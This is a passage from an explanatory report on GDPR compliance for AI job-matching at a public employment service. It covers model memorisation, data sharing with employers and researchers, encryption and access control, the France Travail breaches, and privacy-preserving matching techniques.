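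| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The earlier infringement does not affect use; the GDPR still covers any personal data that people enter |

The last situation is hard to reconcile with Norway's sandbox, where NAV could lawfully use its sick-leave model only if it had developed it lawfully. Under the EDPB's approach, NAV might have been able to use the model despite unlawful training, if it could prove that nobody could recover patients' data from it. This could reward a service for training a model before checking whether the training was lawful. The service would still risk a fine, and the EDPB notes that regulators can order it to erase the dataset or even the model, where that is proportionate.

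### Hamburg's contrary view

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different position in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that large language models contain no personal data. Training splits text into tokens and adjusts weights to reflect how the tokens relate, so the model stores no sentence about Pavel and no identifier that points to him. According to the paper, correct information about someone in an answer does not prove that the model had stored it, and extraction attacks may require disproportionate effort or break the law.

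Storing a language model would then not count as processing personal data. People could exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model's weights. Unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the model either.

Hamburg's argument is strongest for people who appear once or twice in a very large training set. If nobody can extract anything about them, calling the weights their personal data achieves little, and they could hardly exercise a right of access to several billion numbers. Hamburg's position is also simpler for services to apply than the EDPB's test, which requires technical evidence for each model.

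But the form in which data are stored does not alone determine whether they are personal. A compressed file contains no readable sentences either, and it is still personal data if somebody can unpack it. Extractions from GPT-2 and ChatGPT show that some models retain text that people can recover at modest cost. A Munich court reached a similar conclusion in copyright law in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because simple prompts could reproduce them. That ruling is not binding on GDPR questions, and popular lyrics occur far more often in training data than a job seeker's file. Hamburg may well be right about many models and many people, but the service has to test whether this holds for its own model.

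### A scoring model and a fine-tuned language model

The two types of model in Veldania's service would probably differ in whether they count as personal data. Suppose the service trains a small scoring model with 5,000 weights on the work histories, skills and outcomes of 40,000 people. It also fine-tunes a language model with seven billion weights on advisers' notes about the same people, to draft new notes.

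| | Scoring model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per person in the training data | 0.125 | 175,000 |
| Output | A number for each vacancy | Any text |
| Extraction | Difficult, unless a weight reflects one person | Possible, especially for repeated names and phrases |
| Membership inference | Possible for unusual records | Possible, and more likely after several passes through the notes |
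| Likely status | Often anonymous, if tests confirm it | Personal data, unless strong evidence shows otherwise |

The number of weights per person is only a rough guide to how much a model could retain. It falls sharply if the service trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. An adapter with 20 million weights would have 500 per person. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) found that small adapters were less vulnerable to attack than some other ways of fine-tuning, but this does not show that they are anonymous.

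A small model can still reveal personal data. If only one sign-language interpreter appears in the training data and the model has a separate weight for that occupation, the weight may reveal whether she found work. Some methods keep personal data by design. A program that recommends vacancies by looking up similar former clients must store their records. Matrix factorisation, which did well in the experiment with film ratings, learns a separate list of numbers for each user. If the service publishes the model with these lists, it publishes data about its clients.

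Before the service lets either model leave its systems, it can test for memorisation with invented people. For the language model, it could write 400 fictional notes, add 200 of them to the training data and hold back the other 200, then give the trained model the first half of each note. If the model correctly completes 30 of the notes from the training data and none of those held back, it has memorised text that was mixed in with 40,000 real notes, and the service has to assume that it can do the same with Irma's.

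## Sharing job-seeker data with employers, partners, suppliers and researchers

If Veldania's service finds that a model has memorised advisers' notes, it can keep the model inside its own systems, but it still has to share some of its records. Employers want to know who they might hire, training centres need to know who is coming, and another company may run the computers. Several rules together limit this kind of sharing, although no single article of the GDPR bans it. National law is often the strictest of these rules.

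### How the limits arise

Suppose a haulage firm in Orrin needs a stock controller and asks the service for Irma Holt's record. The service needs a legal basis for sending the record, and the firm needs its own for using it. Telling a suitable employer about Irma fits the purpose of finding her work, but letting the firm add her to a mailing list does not. Data minimisation requires the service to leave out the benefit she receives and her country of birth, which the firm doesn't need. The security principle requires the service to prevent unauthorised disclosure, including by an adviser who attaches the wrong file. A national law on official secrecy may forbid the disclosure even if the GDPR allows it.

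Irma can also ask who has received her data. In January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a controller must normally name the actual recipients and not just give categories such as "employers" or "partners". To answer her, a service needs a log of its disclosures.

What a recipient may do with the data depends on its role:

| Recipient | Usual role | What it may normally receive |
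|---|---|---|
| Employer | Separate controller | Profiles of people who applied or agreed |
| Partner agency | Joint or separate controller | What it needs to help its own clients |
| Cloud or model supplier | Processor | What the service instructs it to handle |
| Employment service abroad | Separate controller | The profile the job seeker chose to publish |
| Researcher | Usually a separate controller | Coded records, preferably in a secure environment |

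A recipient's role depends on what it actually does with the data, whatever the contract calls it.

### Employers: sending profiles or ranking inside the service

The service could send the haulage firm every profile that fits the vacancy. Alternatively, it could rank its clients internally, ask the best-placed ones whether they are interested, and identify only those who agree. With invented numbers, the two designs compare like this:

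| | Sending profiles | Ranking inside the service |
|---|---|---|
| People the service considers | 300 | 300 |
| People it asks first | None | 20 |
| Profiles the firm receives | 40 | 6 |
| Profiles of people it does not hire | 39 | 5 |

In the first design, 39 people's profiles go to a company that has no job for them. Some of them may never have wanted to work there, and one may have left the company after a dispute. All 39 lose control over who knows they are looking for work. The company becomes the controller of their data, and the service can no longer delete the company's copies.

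However, internal ranking gives the model more influence over who hears about a job. If the service asks only 20 people, the other 280 may never hear of the vacancy, which brings the design closer to the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. The service can reduce this problem by also advertising the vacancy openly, so that anyone can apply whatever their score.

Finland combines the two designs. Employers can browse applicants' profiles on Job Market Finland, the country's public job platform, which normally publishes them without names or other direct identifiers. According to its privacy statement, work experience, free text or links may still identify someone. An employment authority may give an employer the information needed for recruitment only with the job seeker's written consent. Sharing health information requires specific written consent, and the information must be necessary,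 either because the work has special health requirements or to help someone whose illness or disability makes it hard to find a job.

This use of consent seems to contradict the usual view that job seekers can rarely refuse a public authority freely. Næsborg-Andersen, Frid-Nielsen and colleagues (2021) apply that view to profiling in *Technical report data sources and data protection for algorithm development*, written for HECAT, an EU-funded project that developed a job-search tool with the Slovenian employment service. But they also point out that consent in social or health law can differ from consent under the GDPR. The Finnish authorities give their statutory duties as the ground for processing, so the written consent appears to be an additional condition in national law, not the legal basis. The consent requirement protects job seekers only if they can refuse without risking their benefits.

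Finnish law has one narrow exception for employers. A company that must offer new openings to staff it has dismissed may ask whether a particular person is registered as a job seeker. The authority can answer yes or no without sending anything else from the file.

### Partner agencies and shared files

Employment services increasingly share one file with other organisations that help the same job seekers. If the services and these organisations decide together why and how to use the file, they are joint controllers, and Article 26 requires them to agree who is responsible for what. Job seekers can exercise their rights against any of them.

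Under Finnish law, the KEHA Centre (a state administrative body) and the employment authorities are joint controllers of the national data repository. The KEHA Centre is responsible for data protection by design, security and informing people. Each employment authority handles the other duties for its own customers, who should normally contact it first.

Under the Finnish rules, different partners can also see different parts of the file. A company that provides an employment service can obtain the information it needs to do so, despite the general duty of confidentiality, but it can receive health information only with the customer's individual written consent. The panel that selects people for labour market training can see the application and its attachments. Unemployment funds and Kela, the social insurance institution, can exchange information with the authorities that affects someone's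 right to benefits. The law does not require consent for this exchange, which is more honest than asking permission for something that will happen anyway.

France's full employment act of December 2023 also brought France Travail, the *missions locales* (which support young people), Cap emploi (which supports disabled people) and local authorities into one network. Under the labour ministry's model agreement, France Travail and its partners can even exchange details of checks and sanctions. Sharing this much saves people from repeatedly giving the same information and stops two advisers from sending them on the same course. An adviser helping a 20-year-old find an apprenticeship needs to know what the current plan contains, but it is much less clear that they need to know about an old sanction.

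Access to a shared file therefore needs to be limited by client as well as by field. If 80 of the 50,000 clients in Veldania attend a training centre, its staff should be able to open the relevant fields only for those 80. A partner account that can open all the data is also a security risk. Attackers got into France Travail's systems through such accounts.

### Suppliers of cloud and model services

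Article 28 requires a written contract between controller and processor. The processor must act only on documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, secure the data, help the controller respond to people's requests and allow audits. It needs the controller's permission to bring in another processor, and it must delete or return the data when the service ends.

The rule on instructions prohibits a supplier from training its own models on job-seeker records, although the article does not mention AI training. If a vague contract lets the supplier use data "to improve its products", the supplier can argue that the service has agreed to training. The service would then have to justify disclosing the records to the supplier as a separate controller. A public employment service would find it hard to show that improving a software company's products is part of its task.

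Veldania's contract should therefore state that the supplier may not train on records, prompts, answers or advisers' corrections. Corrections are easy to overlook, but a supplier can learn a lot from what an adviser changed. If the service instructs the supplier to fine-tune a model, the contract must also settle who keeps the weights. Otherwise the supplier could return every record and still keep a model that can reproduce details about Pavel Dorn. Deletion should also cover embeddings, logs and backups.

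Sending data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) requires a further justification under the GDPR. The simplest is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the parties usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether the destination's laws would prevent the recipient from complying with them. Letting a support company outside the area open the records remotely also counts as a transfer, even if the server is in Veldania.

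The Commission's July 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The General Court rejected Philippe Latombe's challenge to the decision in September 2025, and he appealed. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements. A service that relies on the framework should check that the decision still stands and that its supplier is still on the framework's list, and have a plan for moving the data if either changes.

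Keeping data in Europe avoids most of this work. Job Market Finland, for example, transfers none outside the EU and the European Economic Area. But a court in the United States may still order an American parent company to produce data that its subsidiary holds abroad. Keeping readable records from a supplier reduces what it can be made to hand over.

### Employment services in other countries

EURES, the European network of employment services, exchanges vacancies and job-seeker profiles through a shared portal. Under the EURES Regulation of 2016, a national service may pass on someone's profile only with their explicit consent. They can withdraw that consent and restrict who sees the profile or particular details in it. If Irma wants to work across the border, she can publish her warehouse experience on the portal while her benefit history and adviser's note stay in Veldania.

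Data for benefit claims is shared separately from the portal. Under EU rules that coordinate social security, authorities in different countries exchange the information they need to decide someone's entitlement. The Finnish privacy statement includes authorised foreign organisations among those that can exchange this data. Irma can keep her profile off the portal, but two countries could still check whether she claims benefits in both.

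The European Labour Authority, an EU agency, has managed the network's coordination office since 2021. Its *Record of Processing Operations on Personal Data* (2025) concerns an agreement with Skillab, a research consortium of ten partners in six countries, to analyse job advertisements. The record names the agency as controller and an IT unit of the European Commission, which develops the portal, as processor.

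The advertisements should contain no personal data, but the agency has found names, email addresses and telephone numbers in them. National staff check the text before publication, and Skillab's system is supposed to discard anything they miss. This second check is sensible, but it runs after the consortium has received the data. Filtering the advertisements before sending them would be safer, and would matter far more if the free text came from job seekers' profiles.

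### Researchers

Researchers rarely need names, but they often need detailed individual records because averages cannot show which kinds of people a model serves badly. The usual compromise is a secure environment, where approved researchers analyse coded records on a protected server and staff check the results before releasing them. France's secure data access centre, CASD, works this way, and researchers cannot download the files. Even if the coded records are not personal data for a researcher who cannot identify anyone, the service must still justify disclosing them.

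The HECAT team planned to start with anonymised data and hoped eventually to use real clients' data in everyday administration. Its *Interim report on Data Ethics and Use* (Roche, Griffin and Tuite, 2020) treated the pilot's records separately from interviews and public statistics. The Slovenian employment service would keep the pilot records and decide which partners could use them, for what purpose and under what conditions. The report said that agreements with employment services might prevent the team from sharing some data, despite its commitment to openness.

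In *Variational Bayes survival analysis for unemployment modelling*, Boškoski, Perne and colleagues (2021) used daily updates on every job seeker in Slovenia from 2011 to 2020. One of the four authors worked at the employment service. Their model used 19 inputs to estimate how long someone would stay on the register. Trained on 99,139 records from 2011 and tested on the first half of 2012, it correctly predicted whether a person would leave within 180 days in 75.6% of cases. Giving everyone the same answer would have been right in 50.5% of cases.

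Such records would be difficult to make anonymous. The inputs included 215 municipalities and 3,772 occupations, which allow about 811,000 combinations even without age. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues examined the six most influential variables in a version of the HECAT tool and rated only work experience as a low privacy risk. They warned that the others, such as age, benefits and the reason a contract ended, could help someone re-identify people after a breach. They also suggested dropping variables that added little accuracy, such as gender and municipality. A project can reasonably start with data it calls anonymised, but it should test whether people can be re-identified before relaxing any protection.

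Having the employment service inside the project helped with more than access. Griffin, Tuite and colleagues (2023), in *Report and model for developing pathways for disruptive technologies into public services*, describe some negotiation over whether the service was a partner or a client, and say that the available data shaped what the tool could do. The finished tool relied heavily on public labour market statistics, according to HECAT's *Labour Market Visibility* (2023). Job seekers can be recipients too. The tool showed them their own estimated time out of work, and the more personalised of its two estimates used 12 variables. In the pilot, more than 40 people, a small group, saw their estimate and found it insightful.

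Other services have arranged access differently:

- In a separate evaluation of Slovenian policies, the OECD obtained individual records through the national statistical office.
- Finland's KEHA Centre decides on research permits for confidential data in its repository, and the research plan determines what the applicant receives.
- France Travail worked with Bied and colleagues as a partner. One of the six authors was on its staff, and an ethics board approved both experiments. Such approval is a useful check on how researchers treat participants, but it is not a legal basis under the GDPR.

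*JobHop v2* (2026) describes how the Flemish employment service, VDAB, gave researchers about 440,000 CVs under a formal agreement, after masking personal details and rare terms. Masking rare terms is a good idea because an unusual job title can identify someone as easily as a name. The researchers extracted career histories from the CVs and published them as a dataset, after also removing locations and reducing dates to quarters of a year. Publishing the dataset lets others check and improve the work. But a long sequence of jobs can be unique even without a place or an exact date, and nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it.

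### Private agencies and platforms

Private agencies have a good argument for sharing data quickly. A nurse who wants work next week might ask an agency to approach twelve hospitals. A separate form for each hospital would delay her without protecting her from anything she fears. She could instead approve a list of recipients once and exclude her current employer, who might be the only one she wants to hide her job search from.

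In *Data Privacy*, the World Employment Confederation, which represents private employment agencies, calls for clear, practical rules suited to the aims of the labour market. Its European branch has written guidelines on when an agency is a controller and when it is a processor. These are useful because the same agency may be a controller for its own pool of candidates and a processor when it runs a client's payroll. The confederation's claim that matching and data protection involve "no trade-off" is too strong. Good design can reduce the conflict, but leaving health data out of training can make matching somewhat less accurate, and asking people before disclosing their data takes time.

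Platforms raise a different problem because they can train AI on profiles that people published to find work. LinkedIn kept European members' data out of its AI training in 2024. In September 2025 it announced that it would start using this data on 3 November, relying on legitimate interests and letting members opt out (Tar, 2025, *LinkedIn to expand AI training to EU and UK*). Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) described this as part of a wider return to using European data, after regulators had stopped several platforms from doing so the year before.

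LinkedIn had told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, about the plan in March 2025. On 7 November, the DPC (2025) reported that LinkedIn had changed the plan in response to its concerns. LinkedIn narrowed the types of data and the period they covered, explained the opt-out more clearly, and improved its protection of members under 18. It also added filters for sensitive content in certain pages and groups, including posts about trade unions, and supplied more detailed assessments of its legitimate interests and of compatibility with the original purpose. The DPC required a report on the safeguards within five months of the start of training. It saw no need for further intervention at that stage, but stressed that it had not approved the training or found it lawful.

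The changes show that a regulator can obtain real reductions without a fine or a ban. The opt-out is less convincing. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, advised members to object before 3 November because the system could not "unlearn" data it had already used (*LinkedIn and your data*, 2025). Members can object later, but this protects them only from future training. Many job seekers also cannot easily leave a site where recruiters look for candidates. If Irma's adviser helps her set up a LinkedIn profile, he or she should show Irma the opt-out setting before she enters her details.

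### Sending the question to the data

Most of these cases support the design rule that the service should run queries on its own system and return only the answers, rather than copy records to everyone who has a question. The Finnish check on dismissed staff works this way, as does ranking candidates before contacting an employer.

The rule could also help researchers who cannot obtain data. Boškoski and colleagues could not test their model against those of other countries, because privacy rules prevented them from obtaining the other services' records and the services had not published their algorithms. Each service could run the Slovenian program on its own records and report the accuracy. Federated learning applies a similar idea to training. The services would first have to agree on common fields, which is slow work, but they would not have to exchange client files.

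Answers can reveal personal data too. Suppose Veldania lets employers request totals and refuses any total below ten. A former colleague of Irma's, now at the haulage firm, knows that she is the only registered warehouse supervisor in the district with 11 years' experience. They send two queries:

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many clients in the district have a health limitation? | 14 |
| How many do, leaving out warehouse supervisors with 11 years' experience? | 13 |

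Both answers meet the minimum, but the difference between them reveals that Irma has a health limitation, even though no record has left the service. A higher minimum would not help, because the same subtraction works with counts of 140 and 139. The service should give employers a short list of permitted questions, with none about health, and check combinations of queries as well as single ones.

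In other cases the recipient needs more than an answer. When Irma enrols on a stock-control course, the training centre has to know who she is, so the service has to send her name, contact details and the dates she will attend. If the course includes a week in a depot, the centre may also need to know that she cannot lift more than 10 kg. The service can share this only if the law allows it, but Irma can choose to tell the centre herself. The centre has no use for her clicks, her benefit history or the adviser's note.

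## Encryption and access control

Once Veldania's service has decided who may see Irma Holt's record, it has to keep everyone else out. Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key, and access control determines which people and programs can open which data. A service needs both, because encryption does little to stop a thief who logs in with an adviser's account, as happened in France in 2024.

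### What Articles 32 to 34 require

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and how serious the harm to people would be. The article lists encryption among the measures that may be appropriate, alongside pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. Encryption is therefore not compulsory in every case. For example, a locked drawer may be enough for a paper sign-in sheet from a job fair. But a service would struggle to justify not encrypting a database of 50,000 job-seeker records, because encryption is cheap and most database software includes it.

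Under Article 33, the controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too. A breach includes the accidental loss or alteration of data as well as theft.

Under Article 34(3)(a), a service does not have to tell people about a breach of their data if encryption or a similar measure has made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorisation. If somebody steals an encrypted disk from Veldania's service and the key is safe, the service does not have to write to 50,000 clients. If the key was on the same disk, or leaks a month later, the service has to reassess the risk. A thief can also keep the encrypted copy for years and wait for someone to find a weakness in the encryption method.

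Encrypted records are still personal data for anyone who can obtain the key. The matching service can obtain it, so purpose limitation, data minimisation and the other GDPR principles still apply.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and by field

Modern encryption methods are public, and only the key is secret. A common type of key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, which gives about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years on average to find the right one. Attackers therefore look for the key, or for someone who is allowed to use it.

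Encryption in transit protects data while they travel between computers. When Irma's adviser opens her record, the browser checks that it has reached the service's real server, and the two set up a temporary encryption key for that connection. Anyone who intercepts the traffic cannot read it. The service should also encrypt connections between its own machines, such as when it copies records to the training system.

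Encryption at rest protects stored data. The simplest version encrypts a whole disk. The computer loads the key when it starts, and every authorised program can then read the disk as if it were unencrypted. Whole-disk encryption therefore protects against someone who removes the disk, but not against someone who gets into the running system.

With field-level encryption, the service's software encrypts only particular fields, such as health limitations and advisers' notes, before storing them, and uses a separate key for each field. A database administrator who opens Irma's row can see that she has a forklift licence, but sees only scrambled text in place of her lifting limit.

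However, the database can no longer search or sort those fields. Some systems avoid this by always turning the same entry into the same scrambled text, but this can reveal the entries. Suppose 41,000 of the 50,000 clients have "none" in the health field. Anyone who sees one scrambled value 41,000 times can guess that it means "none" and infer that the other 9,000 clients have a health limitation. A safer method adds a random element so that identical entries look different. The course filter that uses Irma's lifting limit then has to run in a program that can decrypt the field.

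### Keeping the keys

The service has to store its keys somewhere, and a key in the same database as the records protects nothing. A common solution uses two layers of keys:

1. The software encrypts each dataset with its own data key.
2. A separate, hardened device holds a master key and uses it to encrypt the data keys.
3. When a program needs a dataset, it sends the encrypted data key to the device.
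4. The device checks whether the program has permission, decrypts the data key, returns it and logs the request.

The master key never leaves the device. To replace this key, the service only has to re-encrypt the short data keys, not every record. The people who manage the keys should not also manage the database, so that no single employee can copy the records and decrypt them.

A service that loses its encryption keys also loses the data they protect. If it then cannot pay benefits, the loss is a breach even if no data was stolen. The service therefore needs a spare copy of the master key in a different, equally secure place.

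### Which measure stops which threat

| Threat | Encryption at rest | Encryption in transit | Field-level encryption | Limited access rights and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk | Stops it if the key is elsewhere | No effect | Protects the chosen fields | No effect |
| Intercepted traffic | No effect | Stops it | Protects fields that are still encrypted when sent | No effect |
| Hijacked adviser account | No effect | No effect | Protects only fields the adviser cannot open | Limits the loss and can reveal the attack |
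| Curious database administrator | Little effect | No effect | Protects the chosen fields if the administrator has no key | Discourages and can reveal misuse |
| Cloud supplier under a court order | No effect if the supplier has the key | No effect | Protects the chosen fields if only the service has the key | No effect |

The last row depends on where the work takes place. If the supplier only stores encrypted backups, it has nothing readable to hand over. If it trains the matching model on its own servers, the records are normally readable in those servers' memory during training. Encryption in use addresses this by protecting data while a computer works on them.

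Suppliers can also have weak security. In September 2026, Afpa, a French training agency, reported a possible data theft through a flaw in an outside company's tool for managing accommodation. Up to 1.7 million people may be affected (Loupia, 2026, *Cyberattaque de l’Afpa*). A service that checks only the supplier of its main database could easily overlook a tool like this.

### The France Travail breach of 2024

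In the first quarter of 2024, attackers got into France Travail's information system through the accounts of advisers at Cap emploi, the partner organisations that support disabled people. They used social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access, according to the CNIL's summary of its decision, *Data breach* (2026). The news digest Particle.news' *Cnil Fines France Travail €5 Million for Massive 2024 Data Breach* adds that they posed as advisers and as the IT help desk, and exploited password resets. TechRadar's *French government agency breach may have exposed data on 340k jobseekers* reports that three suspects aged 21 to 23 were later arrested.

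The attackers reached the data of everyone who was on the register or had been on it in the previous 20 years, and of everyone with a candidate account on the agency's website. The data included social security numbers, email and postal addresses, and telephone numbers. They did not reach the complete files, which can contain health data. According to LégiSocial's *France Travail* (2024), France Travail and Cap emploi informed the CNIL on 8 March, and the first estimate was 43 million people. Removing duplicates reduced the figure to 36.8 million, which Digital Watch's *French public office hit with €5 million CNIL fine* also gives.

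On 22 January 2026 the CNIL fined France Travail €5 million for breaching Article 32. It found three failings:

- The login procedure for Cap emploi advisers was not robust enough.
- The agency's logging was inadequate for detecting abnormal behaviour.
- Advisers' access rights were too broad, so they could open data on people they did not support.

Particle.news reports that the system allowed up to 50 password attempts before locking an account. That makes guessing easier, but a lower limit would not have stopped an attacker who had persuaded someone to reset the password. A second proof of identity, such as a code from the adviser's phone, would have been a better obstacle. A physical security key that works only with the genuine website is safer still, because attackers can also trick people into reading out a code.

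The volume of data copied shows how serious the logging failure was. If the attackers copied 36.8 million people's data between 1 January and 8 March, they averaged about 540,000 people a day, and more if they started later. No adviser needs that many records in a day, so even a crude alarm on the number of records accessed per account should have gone off within minutes.

Encryption would have made no difference to this attack. When someone logs in as an adviser, the system checks the account's rights, retrieves the record, decrypts it and sends it over an encrypted connection to that person's screen. It works the same way when a thief uses the adviser's login. France Travail could not have relied on Article 34(3)(a), because the thief could read the data.

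### The fine and the order

The CNIL took into account the number of people and the amount and sensitivity of the data. It also considered that France Travail had identified most of the appropriate measures in its impact assessments before the processing began, but had not implemented them. The CNIL ordered the agency to document its corrections and give a precise schedule for them, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay.

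France Travail (2026) did not appeal, but regretted the severity of the decision. It pointed out that it had introduced two-factor login almost two years earlier and blocks nearly 10,000 malicious acts a year. The fine was half the applicable €10 million maximum and comes to about 14 cents per person affected, so it hardly seems severe relative to the harm.

Warsmann made a better criticism in *Cybersécurité*, a parliamentary question of July 2026, objecting that the fine merely moves money from a public agency to the state budget while no official has faced personal consequences. The victims therefore help pay for the failure as taxpayers. This is a reasonable objection to the fine, but it applies less to the order. The CNIL closed the order on 23 September 2026 because France Travail had complied, and the agency paid no daily penalty, according to the CNIL's *Sanctions*. For a public employment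 service, a deadline with specific corrections may achieve more than a larger fine.

### When attackers create their own accounts

By December 2025, France Travail required two-factor login for all its partners' staff, but it still suffered another large breach. An attacker took over the account of an employee who requested access rights for colleagues at a *mission locale*, a partner organisation that supports young people. The attacker used that authority to create two new accounts, which gave access to the files of about 1.6 million young people (France Travail, 2025). The agency already required people in this role to take a course and pass a test before using the system.

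Two-factor login offers little protection once an attacker can create accounts, because the attacker may control the second factor for a new account. A service should therefore require a second person to approve each new account and initially limit the account to very few records. Employees who manage access rights do not necessarily need to read clients' files.

The harm from a breach can also continue long after the agency has closed the accounts. On 18 November 2026, a seller on a criminal forum offered 1,551,344 records attributed to France Travail. Lazzaroni (2026), in *France Travail*, examined a sample of 24,999 records and found that almost 92% belonged to people under 30, which fits the December breach. In 23,826 records, the social security number passed a mathematical check and matched the person's sex and date of birth. The link to the breach remains unconfirmed. The sample also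 shows whether each person is still registered as a job seeker, which France Travail had not listed among the exposed data, so either the breach exposed more than the agency knew or at least some of the data came from elsewhere.

In October 2026 another hacker claimed to have the details of more than 62,000 France Travail staff. The agency was still checking the claim on 9 October (Bayard, 2026, *France Travail enquête sur une nouvelle fuite de données*). If the claim is true, the list would help attackers repeat the kind of impersonation that worked in 2024.

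### A breach does not prove that security was inadequate

The CNIL describes Article 32 as an "obligation of means", meaning that a controller must take suitable measures but need not guarantee that nobody will ever defeat them. The Court of Justice reached the same view on 14 December 2023 in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21). Hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's systems in 2019 and published data on millions of people. One of the people affected sued for compensation, fearing that someone would misuse the data.

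The Court held that a breach alone does not prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate. Otherwise, a controller could never show that it had done what Article 32 requires. A court has to examine the measures and the risks they were meant to address.

However, the Court also held that the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. A controller cannot avoid paying compensation simply because criminals caused the damage. It must prove that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage if they prove that they suffered it.

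If an attacker tricks one of Veldania's advisers into revealing a password and a login code, the service has a good chance of proving that its security was appropriate if the account can open only the records of the adviser's 120 clients and an alarm locks it after 40 unusual requests. It doesn't have a good chance if the account can open all 50,000 records and nobody notices for a month. Even with the stronger controls, the service would need records of its risk assessment, its tests and the date it introduced each measure. France Travail's impact assessments counted against the agency because they proved that it knew which security measures were missing.

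Strict access rights also cause problems when an adviser is ill or a client goes to the wrong office. Veldania's service could let advisers open a colleague's file up to 20 times a day, provided they enter a reason, and notify a supervisor each time. A hijacked account could then expose 140 people on the first day, still far fewer than 50,000.

### Training copies, embeddings, logs and backups

A matching system creates several more copies of job-seeker data, and these are often less well protected than the main register. Digi, the Hungarian company in the case about copied records, lost control of its customers' data through a forgotten test database.

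The training copy attracts attackers because it holds hundreds of thousands of histories in one place. The training program has to read them, but data scientists rarely need to. The service can give the program the decryption key only during each training run, and let staff work with error rates and a small invented dataset. If a data scientist has to investigate a strange result, the service can grant access to a few records for a few hours. Nobody should be able to download the copy to a laptop.

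Embedding stores are harder to protect with encryption because ordinary similarity search has to read the embeddings unencrypted. The service can encrypt the stored files and backups, but the search program will still hold readable embeddings in memory. The program should therefore return only the matching vacancies or passages, never the embeddings, which could help someone recover the original data from stolen ones.

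The search program also needs to search only the notes that the adviser is allowed to read. Suppose a language model answers questions through its own account, which can read all advisers' notes. An adviser who asks for "clients with back problems who worked in a warehouse" could then receive a passage about Irma, even if the ordinary system would not let the adviser open her file. The service can prevent this by filtering the notes by the adviser's access rights before the search begins. Instructing the model to keep other clients' data secret is not enough, because the model might still reveal the data.

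Logs are necessary for detecting attacks, but they can become a second copy of the data. An entry needs to record only that adviser 212 opened record 480217 at 10:14 to plan support, not what the record contained. The service should keep logs on a separate system where advisers and database administrators cannot alter them, since an intruder with enough rights will try to delete the evidence. Prompts sent to a language model need tighter protection than ordinary log entries because they may contain health details.

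Backups protect against accidents and ransomware. At least one copy should be out of reach of the accounts that run the main system, or an attacker who takes over those accounts could destroy the backups too. The service should encrypt its backups, store the keys separately and regularly practise restoring the data. Restoring an old backup can reopen accounts that have since been closed, so the service has to check access rights before anyone logs in.

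### The proposed change to breach notification

The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law, would relax the duty to notify regulators of data breaches. As Cornelißen describes it, a controller would have to report a breach only if it is likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. Each country would have a single reporting point that also accepts reports under other EU laws, such as those on cybersecurity, whereas the Commission had proposed one reporting point for the whole EU.

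The effect would be greatest for breaches of moderate seriousness:

| Breach at Veldania's service | Report to the regulator now? | Under the Council's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Thief takes an encrypted backup; the key is safe and another copy exists | Probably not | No |
| Adviser sends 30 clients' names and telephone numbers to the wrong employer | Yes, unless a risk is unlikely | Probably not |
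| Attacker copies 50,000 records, including health limitations | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 96 hours |

The EU's data protection authorities support simpler notification, according to DWF's *Tech / Data* (2026), a law firm newsletter. Regulators have limited staff, and reading a report about every misdirected email may not be the best use of their time. The extra day would also give a service more time to find out what happened before reporting it.

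However, the service would decide whether the risk is high, and it has an interest in deciding that the risk is not. Small breaches can also be early signs of a larger problem. Suppose an attacker hijacks one partner account and opens 25 records before the password changes. Under the Council's version, the service might reasonably consider this too minor to report. Under the present rule, the regulator would probably hear of it and could ask how many other records that account could open.

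## Matching without exposing the records

Ordinary encryption does not protect a job seeker's record while a matching model is scoring it, because the program has to decrypt the record first. If a cloud supplier runs the program, the supplier could read the decrypted record. A similar problem arises when several employment services want to train one model together without showing each other their clients' files.

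Four techniques reduce this exposure:

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The record and its scores | The supplier that calculates the scores | Slow calculation and much larger data |
| Secure enclave | Data in memory | The supplier's staff and other software | Reliance on the chip's security |
| Federated learning | The original records | The other services and the coordinator | Model updates can still leak data |
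| Differential privacy | The effect of any one person's record | Anyone who sees the result | Lower accuracy, especially for small groups |

No employment service is known to use any of these methods for everyday job matching. The closest examples are a Dutch trial with encrypted income data and an Italian project that was starting a pilot in early 2026.

### Scoring an encrypted vector

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. One method, Paillier, dates from 1999 and has two keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a number, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Serengil and Ozpinar (2025), in *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, give the formula for encrypting a number m:

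E(m) = g^m × r^n mod n²

Here n is the product of two large prime numbers that only the key holder knows, g is a fixed public number, and r is a new random number each time. "Mod n²" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n². Because r changes, two clients with the same entry get different ciphertexts (encrypted values). Two useful properties follow from the rules for exponents:

- E(a) × E(b) decrypts to a + b.
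- E(a)^k decrypts to k × a.

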